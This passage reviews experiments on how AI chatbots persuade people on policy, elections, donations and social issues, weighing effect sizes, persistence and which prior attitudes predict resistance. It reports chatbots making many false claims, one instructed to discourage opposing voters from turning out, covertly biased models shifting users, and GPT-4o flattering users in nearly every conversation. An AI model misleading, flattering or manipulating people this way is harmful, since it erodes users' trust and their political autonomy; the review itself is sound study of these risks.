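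The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false ones were not more persuasive. The simplest explanation for the inaccuracy is that a model producing many claims soon runs out of true ones. Accuracy could also improve without a detectable change in persuasiveness, as it did when models were trained on transcripts of successful conversations.

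If facts change minds, people should change their opinions more on issues where a chatbot can offer many relevant facts they haven't heard, which might include hospital funding. Someone whose opinion on abortion rests on a moral principle could hear many statistics and find none that matter to them. This is a conjecture, because the researchers varied the models' instructions but not how many useful facts were available on an issue.

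In both of Chen and colleagues' experiments, telling chatbots to use facts gave no overall advantage over simply telling them to persuade. GPT-5 did much worse with the fact instructions. Its effect, measured as a share of people, fell from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. Claude and Grok seemed to do slightly better. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers had GPT-5.2 rate the conversations. Heavy use of sources and numbers had no clear link with opinion change, while urging people to act, for instance by signing a petition, had the strongest link. However, a chatbot may suggest a petition mainly to people it has already convinced.

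### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

Comparing chatbots with skilled human persuaders also tests whether the supply of facts matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in Britain on influencing people's opinions or donations, with 6,923 participants. Three of the experiments covered ten policy positions. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. They communicated by text, and participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group discussed a neutral topic with an AI.

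In the first two experiments, conversations with AI moved people by an average of 13.9 points. The debaters had researched and practised, and could win £1,000 bonuses, but their effect was 6.0 points smaller than the AI's. Debaters then used a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at key moments. Their effect was still 4.1 points smaller than the AI's. In the third experiment, 19 canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, moved people by 6.9 points, about 6 points less than the AI did.

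Speed and length explain much of the AI's lead. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. This supports the link between facts and persuasion, but having fewer facts may not be the only cause, since shorter and slower messages are also less impressive. People could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (r = .05) with their sense that the persuader had lied.

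The fourth experiment tested charitable donations instead of policy opinions. Participants in one group talked to canvassers from a company that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children, and those in another talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what donations achieve. Participants then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and the donors who had talked to it also gave larger amounts. The sums were small, and few people object to helping children, so the result does not show that the AI could get people to pay for a cause they oppose.

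Most of these effects faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments answered, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The part of GPT-4o's effect that remained after a month in the earlier British experiments may therefore also shrink over the following months.

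Hackenburg and colleagues also measured the AI's advantage over human persuaders on each of the ten policies. A larger advantage on one policy may mean that the humans argued it badly, rather than that people's opinions on it were easier to change.

### Why beating humans does not measure resistance

The same problem affects attempts to compare topics by combining studies of AI and human persuaders. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 results from seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total. Each study compared an AI with people or with messages written by people. The average difference in persuasiveness was close to zero (0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09). The search for studies ended in May 2025 and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the newer results against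 debaters and canvassers are a better guide to current chatbots.

Hölbling and colleagues also tested whether the AI's advantage differed between politics, health and other subjects. On its own, subject made no significant difference (p = .338). After accounting for the model and whether people had a conversation or read a single message, they found that the AI's advantage was 0.22 standard deviations smaller on politics than on health (p = .008). This second analysis estimated six quantities from only 12 results, which the researchers warn is too few, so the difference could easily be noise.

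Even a much larger meta-analysis of this kind could not show that people resist persuasion more on politics, because it measures the AI's advantage over human writers, not how far people move. Suppose an AI and a human writer each move people by 4 points on immigration and by 12 points on sunscreen. The AI has no advantage on either topic, so the subject appears not to matter, although people moved three times as far on sunscreen. If the human writer moved people by only 2 points on immigration and by 13 on sunscreen, the AI would have an advantage on immigration and a disadvantage on sunscreen, although opinions on immigration would still be harder to change.

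The seven studies also differed in ways that make politics and health hard to compare. All four health results came from single messages, while four of the six political results came from conversations. For two of the health results, people rated how effective a message seemed rather than reporting their own opinion.

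## Candidates, parties and ballot measures

A choice between two presidential candidates should be among the hardest opinions to change, because most voters have heard about the candidates for years and many are loyal to a party. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and before a Massachusetts vote on psychedelic drugs. The chatbots only slightly changed Americans' preferences between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. The effect was more than three times as large in Canada and Poland, and larger still for the psychedelics vote.

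### Three elections

In the American experiment, which ran from late August to early November 2024, 2,306 people rated their preference from 0 (strongly Harris) to 100 (strongly Trump) and their chance of voting. Each person talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for Harris or Trump. About half were assigned to discuss policy and the rest to discuss the candidates' personalities. People picked the subject that mattered most to them from 19 policy issues or 19 traits, such as integrity, and explained how they thought the candidates differed on it. The chatbot received these answers and exchanged three rounds of messages with the participant, who then gave both ratings again. The chatbot combined GPT-4o with a model from the search company Perplexity and could look up recent information.

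The chatbot was instructed to be polite and factual, to encourage its candidate's supporters to vote, and to discourage the other side's supporters from voting, for instance by arguing that one vote makes no difference.

The published procedure shows that the researchers told American participants the AI was neutral and revealed its aim only afterwards, although Nature Asia (2025) reported that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Orchinik and Rand's warnings roughly halved attitude change, so a campaign that announced its chatbot might persuade fewer people.

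The Canadian experiment had 1,530 participants and was about the contest between the Liberal Mark Carney and the Conservative Pierre Poilievre. The Polish one had 2,118 and was about the contest between Rafał Trzaskowski, the mayor of Warsaw, and Karol Nawrocki, the more right-wing candidate. Both took place in 2025. The conversations covered only policy, and the chatbots no longer discouraged anyone from voting. Participants talked to a GPT or DeepSeek model or, in Canada only, a Llama model. The models did not differ significantly in persuasiveness.

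None of the three experiments had a control group that talked to a neutral chatbot. The main result is therefore the gap in final ratings between people who talked to one candidate's chatbot and people who talked to the other's, adjusted for their initial ratings. If each chatbot moves people 5 points towards its own candidate, the gap is 10 points.

| Election | People given the standard instructions | Gap between opposing chatbots (95% interval) |
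|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 points (2.0 to 3.7) |
| Canada | 766 | 10.0 points (7.5 to 12.6) |
| Poland | 523 | 9.9 points (6.7 to 13.2) |

Vargiu and Nai wrote in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) that the American conversations increased support for a candidate by around 2 to 3 points. If that figure comes from the gap, it combines both chatbots' effects, and the average effect of one chatbot would be about 1.4 points.

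Voters who heard the case for the other side moved more than the average. Likely Trump voters moved about 4 points towards Harris, and likely Harris voters moved less far towards Trump. The published regression gives a rough idea of how much less. Among people who started one standard deviation closer to Trump than average, the two chatbots' effects differed by about 3.7 points, compared with 2.1 among people equally far on Harris's side. The pro-Trump chatbot therefore probably moved Harris voters by about 2 points at most, unless the pro-Harris chatbot moved some of them away from Harris.

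Opposition voters in Canada and Poland moved much further. In replies to referees published in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2025), the researchers reported that chatbots won over roughly 10% of those who had not initially supported their candidate, measured as a share of people rather than points on the rating scale. In the whole American sample, the share intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after conversations with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points after conversations with the pro-Trump one.

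More than a month later, 84% of the American participants answered again. Lin and colleagues estimated that about a third of the effect remained, because people whose ratings moved further during the conversation were also further from their first rating at the follow-up. This method can overstate persistence, because someone who corrects a careless first answer may repeat the corrected answer a month later even if the chatbot had no influence. The researchers think such confounding is unlikely because only about eight minutes separated the first two ratings, but that is long enough to correct a careless answer. Comparing the two groups directly at the follow-up gives a difference of about 0.7 points, which is not statistically significant. The groups still differed by 3 percentage points in the share intending to vote for Harris, but not in the share intending to vote for Trump.

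### A vote on psychedelics

In the week before the 2024 election, 501 people took part in an experiment on Question 4, a Massachusetts proposal to legalise and regulate psychedelic substances. They rated their position from 0 (strongly no) to 100 (strongly yes). Those who were firmly opposed or firmly in favour in their first rating talked either to a chatbot that argued against their view or to one that argued that cats are better than dogs. The others talked to a chatbot that argued for either "yes" or "no".

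| First rating | Comparison | Difference in final rating (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | "Yes" chatbot and cat chatbot | 14.8 points higher (6.0 to 23.7) |
| 20 to 80 | "Yes" chatbot and "no" chatbot | 22.7 points higher (17.0 to 28.5) |
| Above 80 | "No" chatbot and cat chatbot | 5.6 points lower (2.3 to 8.9) |

The 22.7 points are nearly eight times the American presidential gap, but this exaggerates the contrast because the middle group leaves out everyone with a firm view. It is fairer to compare people who heard the case against their own side. Firm opponents of Question 4 moved 14.8 points, compared with about 4 for likely Trump voters. Firm supporters moved only 5.6 points, with an interval that includes 4, so they were almost as hard to move as the Trump voters. The presidential figure is also a before-and-after change, whereas comparison with the cat chatbot removes ordinary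 drift from the two Question 4 figures.

The arguments against psychedelics may have been weaker than those in favour, or supporters may have thought about the subject more. The difference between the two firm groups is uncertain, since a rough calculation puts it at 9.3 points with a margin of error of about the same size.

Participants' opinions on legalising psychedelics moved in the same direction as their voting intentions. None of the three groups significantly changed its opinion on cannabis, so participants were not simply giving more drug-friendly or drug-hostile answers to please the researchers.

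### Opponents, supporters and the undecided

Many supporters start near their candidate's end of the scale and have little room to move, so their smaller change does not show that they ignored the chatbot. The same limit affects answers about turnout. At least half of each candidate's supporters in the American experiment already rated their chance of voting at 100. Among Trump supporters who started below 100, those who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot finished 4.0 points higher than those who talked to the pro-Harris one. Among those already at 100, the difference was 0.8 points. For Harris supporters, the corresponding differences were 5.2 and 0.5 points. The chatbots that tried to talk opponents out of voting had no detectable success.

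Lin and colleagues suggest that the chatbots won votes both by changing opponents' preferences and by making supporters more likely to turn out. That would explain why the change in intended votes did not differ significantly between opponents and supporters in the American experiment, even though opponents' preferences changed more.

Undecided people are easiest to study in the Massachusetts experiment. If the two chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved the middle group by about 11 points, between the effects on firm opponents and firm supporters, so being undecided did not make people unusually easy to persuade. They may have been less certain, but they also had less room to move.

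In the first round of the Polish election, with several candidates, the share choosing Nawrocki was 6.3 percentage points higher among people who had talked to his chatbot than among those who had talked to Trzaskowski's. In a runoff between the two men, the difference was 13.3 points. One possible reason for the increase is that supporters of the eliminated candidates had to choose again, and many of them may have had no strong preference between the finalists.

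### Why the American effect was smaller

In their replies to referees, Lin and colleagues suggested that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that new facts made less difference. This fits Broockman and Kalla's finding that voters are easier to persuade about less familiar candidates. It also fits the larger effect on opinions about psychedelics and the researchers' report that politically involved people generally changed their views less.

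Stronger party loyalty could produce the same pattern. Question 4 had no candidate or party name attached, and politically involved people may be more loyal as well as better informed. The American chatbots also left feelings towards Democrats and Republicans unchanged, while the Canadian ones made people feel about 2 to 4 points warmer towards the party they argued for. Americans may have changed their view of a candidate without changing their party loyalties, or the conversations may have been too unpersuasive to affect anything else.

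American preferences also started further apart, and a person's first rating predicted 94% of the variation in final ratings, compared with 79% in Canada and Poland. Americans evidently held steadier preferences, but this doesn't show whether knowledge or loyalty was the reason. More Americans also started near the ends of the scale, so more supporters had no room to move further toward their candidate.

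The psychedelics experiment found much larger effects in the last week of the same campaign, so timing alone is an unlikely explanation, and Americans are probably not hard for chatbots to persuade in general. Differences between the samples could still matter, since the researchers recruited different people in each country.

The American effect probably looked smaller partly because about half the Americans discussed personality, which was less persuasive than policy. Everyone in Canada and Poland discussed policy. Among Americans who did the same, the gap between the chatbots was about 3.8 points, so the Canadian and Polish effects were about 2.6 times the comparable American one, rather than 3.5 times.

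The American chatbots also had to persuade people who opposed a candidate to like that candidate but not to vote. Referees Vargiu and Nai warned in the paper's *Peer Review File* that this could create a mixed message. An argument for staying at home takes up space in a short conversation and may arouse suspicion. The researchers could have measured the effect by randomly removing the instruction to discourage voting, but they gave it to every chatbot that talked to an American opponent.

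Random assignment separates the effect of which side the AI argued for from the effect of whether it focused on policy or personality, but it doesn't separate the effect of familiarity with the candidates from that of party loyalty. An experiment could do this by using unfamiliar candidates and randomly showing or hiding their party. Many congressional candidates in the November 2026 US midterms would suit such a test.

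### Removing facts and personal details

In Canada and Poland, the researchers instructed some chatbots to persuade without facts or evidence. These chatbots relied on metaphors, for example comparing Carney to a skilled gardener tending the economy. The gap between opposing chatbots fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland.

The instructions that prohibited facts also prohibited rationality, counterevidence and critical thinking, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of facts. One referee called the prompt "extremely lobotomizing". The restricted chatbots also pre-empted likely objections less often. The drop shows that the ordinary chatbots depended on evidence and argument together, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

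Nawrocki supporters moved 3.3 points away from him after talking to the pro-Nawrocki chatbot that could not use facts. Lin and colleagues attribute this shift to the chatbot, which would make it a rare case of backlash. But supporters near the end of the scale tend to drift towards the middle anyway, and the experiment did not include a neutral conversation for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the shift was drift.

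Other Polish participants talked to chatbots that gave general arguments instead of responding to their particular concerns. The gap was 8.4 points, not significantly smaller than with personalised arguments. But the interval for the difference runs from a 6.0-point decrease without personalisation to a 2.9-point increase, so personalisation might still account for more than half the effect. In a fourth version, the chatbot's instructions had no detailed advice on how to persuade. The gap was 8.1 points, which also did not differ significantly from the standard version's. This suggests that a campaign could make a persuasive chatbot without carefully written instructions.

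The American evidence that conversations about policy persuade more than conversations about personality is not very secure. Policy conversations produced a gap of about 3.8 points and personality conversations about 1.9 (p = .035), but the p-value rose to .066 when the researchers excluded 65 people who had failed an attention check. It is still plausible that policy is more persuasive, since a chatbot can offer more new facts about a tax plan than about a famous person's honesty.

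### Accuracy on the two sides

A Perplexity model rated the accuracy of the chatbots' claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). In the American election, the pro-Trump chatbot scored 22.5 points lower on average than the pro-Harris one. The difference was greatest at the start. Assuming steady change, the pro-Trump chatbot's estimated score rose from about 53 in its first message to about 83 in its last, while the pro-Harris chatbot's rose from about 88 to about 92.

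To check for political bias in the ratings, the researchers asked 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans to judge a sample of 80. The group's average response to each rating leaned towards agreement. The researchers also had 12 other language models write opening replies for Trump and for Harris, and the pro-Trump replies again scored lower.

But the scores measure more than factual accuracy. The rating model gave 20 out of 100 to a passage defending Trump's support for school choice, partly because the passage left out the case against the policy. A passage praising Harris's transparency scored 0, with the explanation that it was subjective and biased. A message can therefore score badly for being one-sided, even though the researchers had asked the chatbots to argue for one side.

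The pattern was also much weaker elsewhere. Under the standard instructions, the chatbots for the right-leaning candidates scored about 2 points lower on accuracy in Canada and 6 points lower in Poland. On psychedelics, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two sides.

The pro-Trump chatbot was less accurate than the pro-Harris one, but it was not more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The experiments are only weak evidence for this, because the researchers did not randomly vary how accurate the claims were. A pro-Harris chatbot that made equally inaccurate claims might have been more or less persuasive than the one participants talked to.

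### Do the results count against motivated reasoning?

In their replies to referees, Lin and colleagues argued that their results are clearly inconsistent with theories of politically motivated reasoning, which, as they read them, predict that unwelcome facts will have little effect. Yet opponents changed their views more than supporters did, and the chatbots were much less persuasive when they didn't use facts.

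The results count against the strongest version of the theory, in which unwelcome evidence does not move partisans at all. They are weaker evidence against the version Andrew Little defended in the discussion of Coppock's book, in which motives reduce the effect of evidence without reversing it. Opponents moved more, but this does not rule out Little's version, because they had much further to move.

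Suppose a chatbot argues for a position of 100 on a scale where 100 means strong support for Trump. A Trump supporter at 95 welcomes the argument and moves 16% of the distance to 100, or 0.8 points. A Harris supporter at 5 discounts it and moves only 4% of the distance, or 3.8 points. She moves almost five times as far as he does, despite giving the argument a quarter of the weight, because she starts much farther from 100.

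Motivated reasoning could also explain the small American effect, if people care more about defending their side in a contest between Trump and Harris than in a vote on psychedelics. But familiarity could explain the same difference, and the researchers did not measure or vary how much people wanted to keep their opinions. Testing people who lean only slightly towards one candidate would leave room for opinions to move in both directions, but these people may have little wish to protect their views.

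## What a person already believes and knows

The election experiments compared whole contests, so they could not separate what voters knew about a candidate from how loyal they were. Another approach is to compare individuals, who differ in how much they care about the same topic. Abortion divides Americans, but some have hardly thought about it, and a few parents care passionately about school uniforms. If resistance to persuasion depends on the topic, even indifferent people should be hard to move on abortion. Each participant's view before the conversation should predict the outcome better than the topic does if resistance depends on the person instead.

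### Measuring how strongly the public feels

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate either GPT-4 or another person on one of 30 topics. Their paper is the published version of the 2024 working paper from which Liu and colleagues took their two statements. Participants rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5, and a computer then randomly assigned them a side to argue. They wrote an opening argument, a rebuttal and a conclusion in about ten minutes, then rated their agreement again. GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage. In half the debates, the opponent received personal details about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation.

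To choose the topics, the researchers had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rate 60 candidates, with 20 people rating each. In the working paper, Salvi and colleagues defined the strength of opinion on a topic as

S = (1/N) Σ |3 − A|

Here N is the number of raters and A is each rater's agreement from 1 to 5. S is the average distance from the neutral answer, 3, and runs from 0 to 2.

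If 20 people rate a divisive proposal and ten answer 1 while ten answer 5, everyone is 2 steps from neutral, so S = 40/20 = 2. If the public is indifferent and all 20 answer 3, S = 0. The average answer is 3 in both cases, so only S distinguishes them. But S is also 2 if all 20 people answer 5, even though nobody disagrees. The researchers therefore also calculated the gap between the number of people who agreed and the number who disagreed, which is 0 for the divided public and 20 for the unanimous one. They dropped the ten most one-sided topics, then the 20 that raters considered least debatable, and sorted the remaining 30 by S into groups of low, medium and high strength.

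Oddly, abortion, the death penalty and enlarging the Supreme Court ended up in the low-strength group, along with whether to keep the penny, while school uniforms and arts education were in the high-strength group. One likely reason is that 20 raters are too few. If raters are split evenly between 0, 1 and 2 steps from neutral, the standard error of S is about 0.18, so a topic with a true strength of 1 could easily score anywhere from 0.65 to 1.35.

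Government surveillance was in the high-strength group and "Are Social Media Making People Stupid?" was in the low-strength group. Liu and colleagues' political and non-political statements therefore came from opposite ends of this scale, yet people's ratings changed equally on both. This would be evidence against the idea that opinions are harder to change on topics the public feels strongly about, if the groups reliably showed how strongly people feel.

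### GPT-4's lead over human debaters

When GPT-4 had access to people's personal details, those who debated it had 81.2% higher odds of ending closer to their opponent's side than those who debated another human (95% interval, 26% to 161%). Without those details, the odds were 21.9% higher, a difference that chance could explain.

Salvi and colleagues also analysed each group of topics separately. GPT-4 with personal details had a significant lead over humans on low-strength and medium-strength topics but not on high-strength ones, where the lead was 64.2% (p = .14). As in Gelman's example, these results do not show that the groups differ, so they are not good evidence that strong opinions resist persuasion. Each analysis used only about a third of the debates, so the interval for the high-strength topics is wide. It runs from 15% lower odds to more than three times the odds, which easily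 includes the overall figure of 81.2%.

Even a real difference between the groups would be hard to interpret, because these figures, like those in Hölbling and colleagues' meta-analysis, measure GPT-4's lead over people. For example, the human debaters may have argued better about school uniforms than about the penny.

The benefit of personal details has also become less certain. The 2025 article reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the details than without them (p = .04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues later found a calculation error and replaced that result in *Author Correction* (September 2026). The corrected estimate is 48.7% higher odds with the details, with an interval from 3% lower to 128% higher (p = .07). Personal details may still help, but the experiment was too small to establish this. Larger experiments, such as those by Hackenburg and colleagues,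 found little benefit.

### Changing an answer is not the same as being persuaded

The working paper, which covered the first 820 participants, analyzed what the researchers called opinion fluidity, meaning whether a person changed their answer in either direction after the debate. The table shows how several measures taken before the debate were related to the odds of a change.

| Measure before the debate | Source of the measure | Change in odds | p-value |
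|---|---|---|---|
| Average knowledge of the topic, per point | Outside raters | −72.9% | < .01 |
| How much the person had thought about it, per point | Participant | −11.0% | .09 |
| Moderate view (2 or 4), compared with neutral | Participant | +73.3% | < .01 |
| Strong view (1 or 5), compared with neutral | Participant | −1% | .97 |
| Medium-strength topic, compared with low | Outside raters | +26% | .24 |
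| High-strength topic, compared with low | Outside raters | +13% | .57 |

Salvi and colleagues found that the strength groups correlated very poorly with how strongly participants felt, and that participants' own answers were far more predictive. This suggests that researchers who want to know how firmly people hold their views should ask them, rather than rely on how a few other people rated the topic.

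People changed their answers less often on better-known topics, and this was the largest association. If half the people debating one topic changed their answer, the estimate implies that only about 21% would do so on a topic rated one point better known on the five-point scale, and about 34% on a topic rated half a point better known. This fits the theory that people resist arguments they have already heard. But the knowledge scores came from the outside raters, so everyone debating a topic has the same score, and a few unusual topics among the 30 could have produced the association. How much participants had thought about the topic was a weaker and less certain predictor.

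The main text of the published article does not report this analysis, so these results come from the smaller sample. The article keeps the strength groups and says that strength reflects how controversial a topic is and "how easy it is to sway opinions about it", but the formula does not measure how easily opinions are swayed.

Fluidity is also a poor measure of persuasion. If 100 people debated each of two topics, 30 might move towards their opponent and 10 away on the first, while 20 moved each way on the second. Fluidity would be 40% on both topics, but only on the first would people have moved towards their opponent overall. Someone who hesitates between 3 and 4 and picks a different one each time also counts as fluid, even if they ignored the debate.

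This matters for the finding that people with moderate views changed their answers more often than neutral people. Some of those changes may have been from 4 to 5, which would mean the debate strengthened a mild opinion. People with strong views changed their answers about as often as neutral people, although they could move in only one direction. Their views may have been less firm than they looked, or some of them may have picked an extreme answer carelessly the first time.

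Party affiliation was the only personal characteristic in the working paper that predicted whether people ended closer to their opponent's side. Republicans had 60% higher odds of doing so than Democrats (p = .02). But the analysis compared 25 categories of people with reference groups, and one significant result in 25 is about what chance would produce. Chen and colleagues' results also raised the possibility that Republicans are more easily persuaded, so it deserves a proper test.

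### Persuading oneself

In most of Salvi and colleagues' debates, people moved slightly away from their opponent. In the working paper, people who debated another human moved an average of 0.22 steps towards the side they had been told to argue, or about 5.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. People who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal details moved 0.14 steps, or 3.5 points, towards its side. The standard error of the GPT-4 figure is about 0.1 steps, so even the most persuasive opponent in the experiment may not have moved people towards its side at all. It did better than human opponents mainly because people did not end up further from its side.

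Ordinary drift probably doesn't explain why people moved away from their human opponents' positions. Because the computer assigned sides at random, drift should have moved about as many people towards their opponent's position as away from it. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants partly persuaded themselves, since they wrote their own arguments before reading anyone else's. Self-persuasion is different from backlash, but the experiment can't fully separate the two because no group wrote arguments without an opponent.

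If writing an argument changes the writer's mind, the same chatbot could affect people differently depending on whether they defend their own view, defend the opposite view or just ask questions. Arguing for a position they dislike may make people more sympathetic to it, while defending their own may make them more committed. People could say what they thought in Liu and colleagues' debates and in most election conversations, but Salvi and colleagues' participants often could not, so their results are an unreliable guide to how they would respond in ordinary conversation.

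Participants who thought they were debating an AI also had 37% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent, whether or not the opponent was one. When the opponent was GPT-4, participants recognised it about three times in four. Salvi and colleagues point out that the belief could have led to the agreement or the other way round. People may find it less embarrassing to concede to a machine than to a person, or they may have read unusually good arguments and concluded that a machine wrote them.

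### Strong opinions on less contested topics

In *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025), 33 participants each defended their own opinions in four debates with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They also read two written arguments, one by a human and one by the model. They rated their agreement from 1 to 7 before and after each debate and each written argument. The model always argued against a participant's initial opinion, and those who started neutral were randomly assigned a side.

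Neither people's initial opinions nor the strength of those opinions significantly predicted how much their opinions changed. The researchers had expected strong opinions to be harder to change and tested this by sorting people into four levels of opinion strength, from neutral to strong.

This is weak evidence that the strength of an opinion doesn't matter. There were only 198 interactions, and the model that included the type of debate and two other factors explained just 6.5% of the variation in opinion change. The researchers also deliberately chose 29 topics on which people were unlikely to have fixed views, such as space tourism and lab-grown meat. Someone can choose 7 for lab-grown meat without ever having defended that view, so the rating may reflect much less commitment than a 7 on abortion, which may come from years of conviction.

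Drift could also have hidden a real difference. People who start at 1 or 7 can drift only towards the middle, and the experiment counted that as persuasion because the model always argued against their opinion. If these people resisted the arguments more than others but also drifted further, the two effects could cancel out. The experiment didn't include a group that received no argument, so we can't tell how much drift there was.

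People who started neutral accounted for only 8% of the interactions but 43.75% of the cases in which someone moved away from the model's side. This could happen even if neutral people aren't especially stubborn. They could move three steps in either direction, while someone who started at 7 couldn't move any further from the model's position. They also had to argue for a side they hadn't chosen, and may have persuaded themselves of it, as Salvi and colleagues' participants seem to have done.

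Timm and colleagues also suggest that some people are generally more disagreeable, because five participants produced 62.5% of the moves away from the model. The published percentages are consistent with 16 such moves, ten of them by these five people. If 16 moves were scattered at random among 33 people with six interactions each, about three people would have two or more. Five is not much higher, so the clustering may be chance. A longer series of conversations with the same people, covering many topics, could test whether some people are consistently hard to persuade.

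Two other factors did matter in this small sample. Women moved further than men (1.0 steps compared with 0.6), and the model persuaded people more when it argued for a proposition than against it (0.96 steps compared with 0.63). The second result resembles what Chen and colleagues found with two liberal policies, but covers more varied topics.

### Obscure laws and a familiar budget

People may be easily swayed on a political question they know nothing about. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) chose obscure topics for part of their experiment so that participants would have few existing opinions. Conservatives usually support two of the topics, covenant marriage (marriage that is harder to dissolve) and international unilateralism. Liberals usually support the other two, multifamily housing and the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law.

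The 299 participants were about half Democrats and half Republicans. Each talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and the researchers did not tell them that it might be biased. Most began by asking it to explain the topic, as they would use a search engine.

Biased models often shifted people against their own party's usual position. On conservative topics, Democrats who used the conservative model had about 2.7 times the odds of a more conservative shift as Democrats who used the neutral model, and the liberal model significantly reduced Republicans' support. On liberal topics, the conservative model raised the odds of a conservative shift about fourfold in both parties. The liberal model had no significant effect beyond the neutral model's on these topics, possibly because the neutral model had already moved people in a liberal direction.

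The results were the same among people who said they had known nothing about the topics. This doesn't show that knowledge makes no difference, because most of the sample may have known nothing about such obscure subjects, and the researchers did not compare these people with a well-informed group. Party labels may also have had little effect because a Republican who has never heard of the Lacey Act is unlikely to know where the party stands on it.

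In a second task, on more familiar topics, participants imagined they were mayors and divided a city's remaining funds between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They then discussed their division with the model and made a final decision. The table shows the average changes, in percentage points of the budget, among people whose model leaned towards the other party.

| Area | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
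|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

The model's bias influenced even people from the opposing party. All eight averages moved in the direction of the bias, and four of these changes differed significantly from those in the group with the neutral model.

The budget task is an imperfect test of familiar topics, though. Everyone has heard of schools and police, but few people have a settled view on whether a city should give schools 30% or 35% of its spare money. A person can accept the model's suggestion to move 5% without giving up any belief about education. Nearly half the participants asked the model for its opinion on the budget, so many were treating it as an adviser. A harder test would ask the same people whether the police deserve more money, since many already have an opinion on that.

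People who said they knew more about AI were somewhat less affected by the bias, but people who noticed the bias were affected as much as those who did not. Fisher and colleagues did not assign knowledge or awareness at random, so neither result shows cause and effect. The second result contrasts with Orchinik and Rand's finding that warnings worked. A warning before the conversation may give people time to become wary, whereas someone who notices the bias halfway through has already read some of the arguments.

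### A subject everyone has heard of

*The AI's Poker Face* studied spoken conversations between GPT-4o and 616 British participants about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, a familiar and divisive question. Before the experiment, participants' answers covered the whole range of a scale from 0 to 10. In conversations of about ten minutes, GPT-4o defended one side, defended the other, or had no assigned position. It was instructed to maintain its side if it reasonably could, but not to persuade anyone.

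Opinions shifted in the intended direction for both assigned positions, so familiarity with the topic did not stop people's views from changing. Because the control group recorded their views aloud instead of talking to the model, this experiment, unlike Salvi and colleagues', can separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of stating one's opinion. The average shifts alone do not show how much the firmest opponents moved.

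The model arguing for feminism shifted opinions more than the one arguing against it, and even the model with no assigned position moved people in a feminist direction. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o argues more effectively for positions it already leans towards. If so, some apparent resistance to persuasion comes from the model's leaning rather than from the topic or the person. People who barely move when a model criticises feminism may have heard a weak argument, and a model with the opposite leaning might persuade the same people easily.

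GPT-4o also flattered people's existing views in nearly every conversation, for example by praising an insight or softening its disagreement. This flattery affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with opinion change. Agreeing with what someone already believes may make a chatbot more pleasant without making its arguments more effective. But with so few flattery-free conversations for comparison, an effect on opinions would be hard to detect.

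Opinions barely shifted in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), in which 266 people read fixed statements about 50 controversial topics or discussed them with an ordinary or personalised chatbot. The experiment didn't compare these topics with uncontroversial ones, so it doesn't show that controversy was the reason.

People can be sure of a conspiracy theory without taking their cue from a political party. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that dialogues with GPT-4 durably reduced belief in such theories, which is good reason to think that firm beliefs can change. Timm and colleagues cite this work as evidence of how much influence a model can have. But a conspiracy theory makes claims about what happened, which a chatbot can answer with facts about a building or a vaccine. A moral objection to abortion contains fewer claims of that kind, so the finding is a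 poor guide to convictions that rest mainly on values.

### Which prior attitudes predict resistance

Familiarity has been the most reliable predictor, though not a perfect one. It fits Salvi and colleagues' debates, the smaller shifts among politically involved people in Lin and colleagues' election experiments, and Xu and colleagues' results for favourable search summaries, but not for unfavourable ones. None of these researchers randomly gave some participants more knowledge beforehand, which would be the most direct test. This is easy to do with an obscure subject such as the Lacey Act, since a random half of the participants could read the main arguments on both sides a week before talking to the chatbot.

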